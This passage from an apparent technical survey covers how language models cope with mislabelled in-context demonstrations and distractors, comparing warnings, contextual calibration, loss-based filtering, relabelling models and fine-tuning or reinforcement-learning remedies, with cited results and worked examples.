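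Neither test used demonstrations, but *MIR-Bench* (2025) did. It tested 15 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. Each task gives examples of a short program's inputs and outputs, and the model must predict the output for a new input. The researchers made between 1/64 and 3/4 of the examples wrong. One version of the prompt gave no warning, one stated that a small portion of the examples were wrong, and one stated exactly how many were wrong.

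The warnings generally made no significant difference. One was misleading when half or more of the examples were wrong, but stating the exact number of wrong examples didn't help either. A warning that 16 of 64 examples are wrong doesn't identify which ones, and a model that already looks for the rule behind most of the examples gains little from the number. When less than an eighth of the examples were wrong, accuracy fell only slightly, so there was also little lost accuracy to recover.

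Asking for more reasoning isn't a dependable alternative. With correct examples, most models on *MIR-Bench* did worse when the prompt required them to write an analysis first. Cheng and colleagues told reasoning models to check earlier drafts before using them, but wrong drafts still harmed the performance of most of the open models.

Stating the rule that the examples are meant to show may help more. Li, Chen and colleagues, in *Debiasing In-Context Learning by Instructing LLMs How to Follow Demonstrations*, point out that one example can fit several rules, and that a model may interpret it differently in different contexts. A company could remove the ambiguity by writing that "urgent" means a whole service is down, but this only works for people who can put their rule into words.

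### Correcting a lean towards one label

If the errors all favour one label, one can measure the model's lean towards it and divide it out. Contextual calibration does this by running the same examples twice, once with the real question $x$ and once with an empty input such as "N/A":

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{p(y \mid \text{examples},\, x)}{p(y \mid \text{examples},\, \text{"N/A"})}$$

The label with the highest score becomes the answer. The next table shows invented probabilities for a prompt in which every example is labeled "cat".

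| Input | "cat" | "dog" | Score of "cat" | Score of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N/A | 0.95 | 0.05 | | |
| barks, fetches sticks | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| purrs, chases mice | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.03 | 0.40 |

The model prefers "cat" for both animals, but the scores give the right answer for each. With permuted labels, the model may have no such preference to correct. If "Positive" and "Negative" are equally common in the examples, the model should give each a probability of about 0.5 on the empty input, so the division changes nothing. Halawi and colleagues measured GPT-J's 28-point gap after correcting for label preferences by another method.

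Liu tried contextual calibration on Pythia-1B with examples that all had the same label. Accuracy rose from 0% to 100% on an arithmetic task and stayed at 0% on a negation task. On the animal task it reached 60%. Liu attributes the remaining 40 points to an effect beyond calibration, but accuracy was no higher with balanced labels, so the negation task is better evidence that calibration has limits. If these scores cover only the label missing from the examples, as Liu's main results do, the 100% on arithmetic could also come from overcorrection, which would make the model get the other label wrong.

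The effect of same-label examples also depends on prompt formatting. Without chat formatting, two instruction-tuned models scored 52 to 87 points lower after same-label examples than after balanced ones. With chat formatting, the gap shrank to 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and reversed for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which favoured the right answer more after the same-label examples. The comparison covered only one model from each family, so it is unclear which result is typical.

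In a chat format, it may also matter who appears to have written the examples. Han and colleagues found that most of their instruction-tuned models accepted a false document more often in a user's message than in the model's own earlier replies. The models also accepted it more often as a separate user message than in the same message as the question. The difference was usually 5 to 8 points, but 22 in Mistral-7B. Keeping doubtful material in the same message as the question is therefore an easy precaution, though the test used documents rather than labelled examples.

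Liu recommends ending the prompt with one correctly labelled example of a different class. In the animal task, this corrected every answer about dogs. None of the six base models scored that well with balanced labels, so the model may have favoured the last label in the prompt. Measuring its accuracy on cats with the same prompt would show whether it did.

### Filtering and relabelling the examples

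A filter is meant to find wrong examples before they reach the prompt. The usual signal is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (2024) compares each example's perplexity with that of similar examples and replaces those that look wrong. This method works only if most of the available examples are right.

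Liang, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Debiasing for Noisy In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, wanted a score that also works when most examples are wrong. They start from the average loss per token of an answer $y$ with $T$ tokens, given its question $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}(y \mid x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

In the researchers' data, the losses of right and wrong answers overlapped so much that loss was almost useless for judging single examples, even though a wrong answer should have a higher loss. One reason is that common answers have a low loss after any question. The researchers therefore divide an answer's loss after the question by its loss without the question, $\mathcal{L}(y)$.

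Suppose "Ouagadougou" is the right answer to one question, with a loss of 2.4 after the question and 6.0 without it. "London" is the wrong answer to another, with losses of 1.6 and 2.0. Dividing the first loss by the second gives 0.4 for "Ouagadougou" and 0.8 for "London", which correctly makes "London" the more suspicious answer. The loss after the question would, on its own, make "Ouagadougou" look more suspicious. A second correction uses artificial examples similar to the one being judged, to allow for subjects the model knows less well. Liang and colleagues report that models often did about as well with prompts filtered this way as with prompts containing only clean examples, even when a very large share of the original examples were wrong.

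The filter relies on the model's knowledge of which answer fits which question. It could probably detect swapped labels on film reviews, but the model can already classify such reviews without examples. It would also tend to reject a company's correct "urgent" tags if they conflict with the word's ordinary meaning. In Operator Induction, "8 ? 6 = 14" and "7 ? 2 = 5" are equally plausible on their own, and only a comparison with the other examples shows which is wrong.

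A relabelling model can make that comparison. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large to read ten examples together and write a corrected list of labels (*In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*). For training, they used a clean 10% sample of each dataset, about 370 to 900 examples. The table shows GPT-Neo-2.7B's percentage accuracy when its prompts contained examples similar to the question.

| Dataset | No wrong labels | No wrong labels, relabelled | Half wrong | Half wrong, relabelled |
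|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 70.3 | 71.1 | 52.5 | 67.4 |
| SST-5 (sentiment, five classes) | 35.6 | 36.6 | 26.4 | 36.2 |
| Tweets (hate speech) | 65.7 | 64.2 | 50.3 | 64.0 |

Relabelling recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy and lowers accuracy by at most 1.5 points when the labels were already right. No method inside the model comes close on wrong demonstrations, but the comparison is unfair because the second model has learned the task from hundreds of correct labels. With two classes and half the labels flipped, the labels in the prompt contain no information, so the corrections on MRPC and the tweets must come from that training. On MRPC, about 84% of the corrected labels were right, compared with 67.4% of GPT-Neo's final answers. These figures cover different inputs, but they suggest that the second model alone could answer the questions better. Kang and colleagues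 don't report how relabelling compares with filling the prompt with examples from the clean sample.

A poor filter can reduce accuracy more than the errors it is meant to remove. Kang and colleagues also tried dropping every example whose label a small classifier, trained on the clean sample, considered unlikely. On MRPC, this lowered GPT-Neo's accuracy from 70.3% to 44.6% when none of the labels were wrong.

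Even a filter that removed every incorrect example could leave some that lower accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered the inputs of examples and gave each altered input its correct answer. Accuracy could fall substantially on sentiment, logic and mathematics problems, especially with smaller models, harder tasks and a larger share of altered examples. Anyone choosing examples therefore has to measure their effect on accuracy as well as check that they are correct.

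When the correct answer to a bad example is known, the error can also stay in the prompt for the model to learn from. *No Need for Explanations* (2025) describes prompts that show a question, a wrong worked answer and then the right one, with or without an explanation of the mistake.

### Training on misleading prompts

The broadest recent comparison of remedies, *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), concerns distractors, which are irrelevant or unhelpful text added to a prompt. The researchers took questions from 11 datasets and added random documents, unrelated chat histories or "hard negatives", which are passages that resemble the question but don't help to answer it. Hard negatives lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0.

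A model can ignore a distractor without losing useful information, but a wrong demonstration has the same form as the correct ones and may appear among examples the model needs.

Lee and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning (training the model to reproduce given answers), reinforcement learning (rewarding it for good answers) and a prompt designed for finding information in long texts. The training questions came with distractors, helpful hints, both or neither. One version of reinforcement learning rewarded only correct final answers, while the other also rewarded the model for quoting or paraphrasing the helpful part of the prompt as it reasoned. The table shows average scores with hard negatives.

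| Model | No remedy | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Reward for the answer | Additional reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Fine-tuning made the scores worse in eight of the nine combinations of model and distractor, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the model losing abilities it already had. Reinforcement learning with the additional reward improved them in all nine, but the largest model gained less than 3 points with each distractor.

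Prompting appears to help the DeepSeek model mostly because of how the scores are averaged. The averages are harmonic means, which depend heavily on the lowest score. The model's score on one customer service test rose from 0.8 to 3.5, and that change alone would raise the average from 6.3 to about 14.

Three forms of context engineering, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt or keeps notes for later use, brought little improvement when tested. The rewriting sometimes removed information that the task required, and the same distractors could mislead the model doing the rewriting.

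A trainer could apply the additional reward to prompts with wrong demonstrations by treating the correct examples as the helpful part of the prompt. The trainer would have to know which examples were correct, but the user wouldn't. This training might also teach a model to distrust unusual labels that a user intends, and the user can't switch it off as they could an intervention on attention heads.

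*Context Parametrization with Compositional Adapters* (2025) compresses each example separately into a small adjustment to the model, then adds the adjustments together. When 2 or 4 of the 16 examples were given wrong labels, an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model lost less accuracy on MMLU's exam questions with this method than with the examples in its prompt. Because the examples are compressed separately, a wrong one can't change how the model processes the others, though it can still shift the combined adjustment.

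*Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (2025) starts from the vectors the model stores when processing the demonstrations and adjusts them by training on those same demonstrations. On MMLU and a second collection of language tasks, this beat ordinary in-context learning even when up to 75% of the demonstrations had wrong answers. MMLU questions have four options, so if the wrong answers are chosen at random, each option is equally likely to be labeled correct at that error rate. The labels then contain no information about which option is right, and any remaining accuracy must come from the model's earlier training and from the questions and format of the demonstrations.
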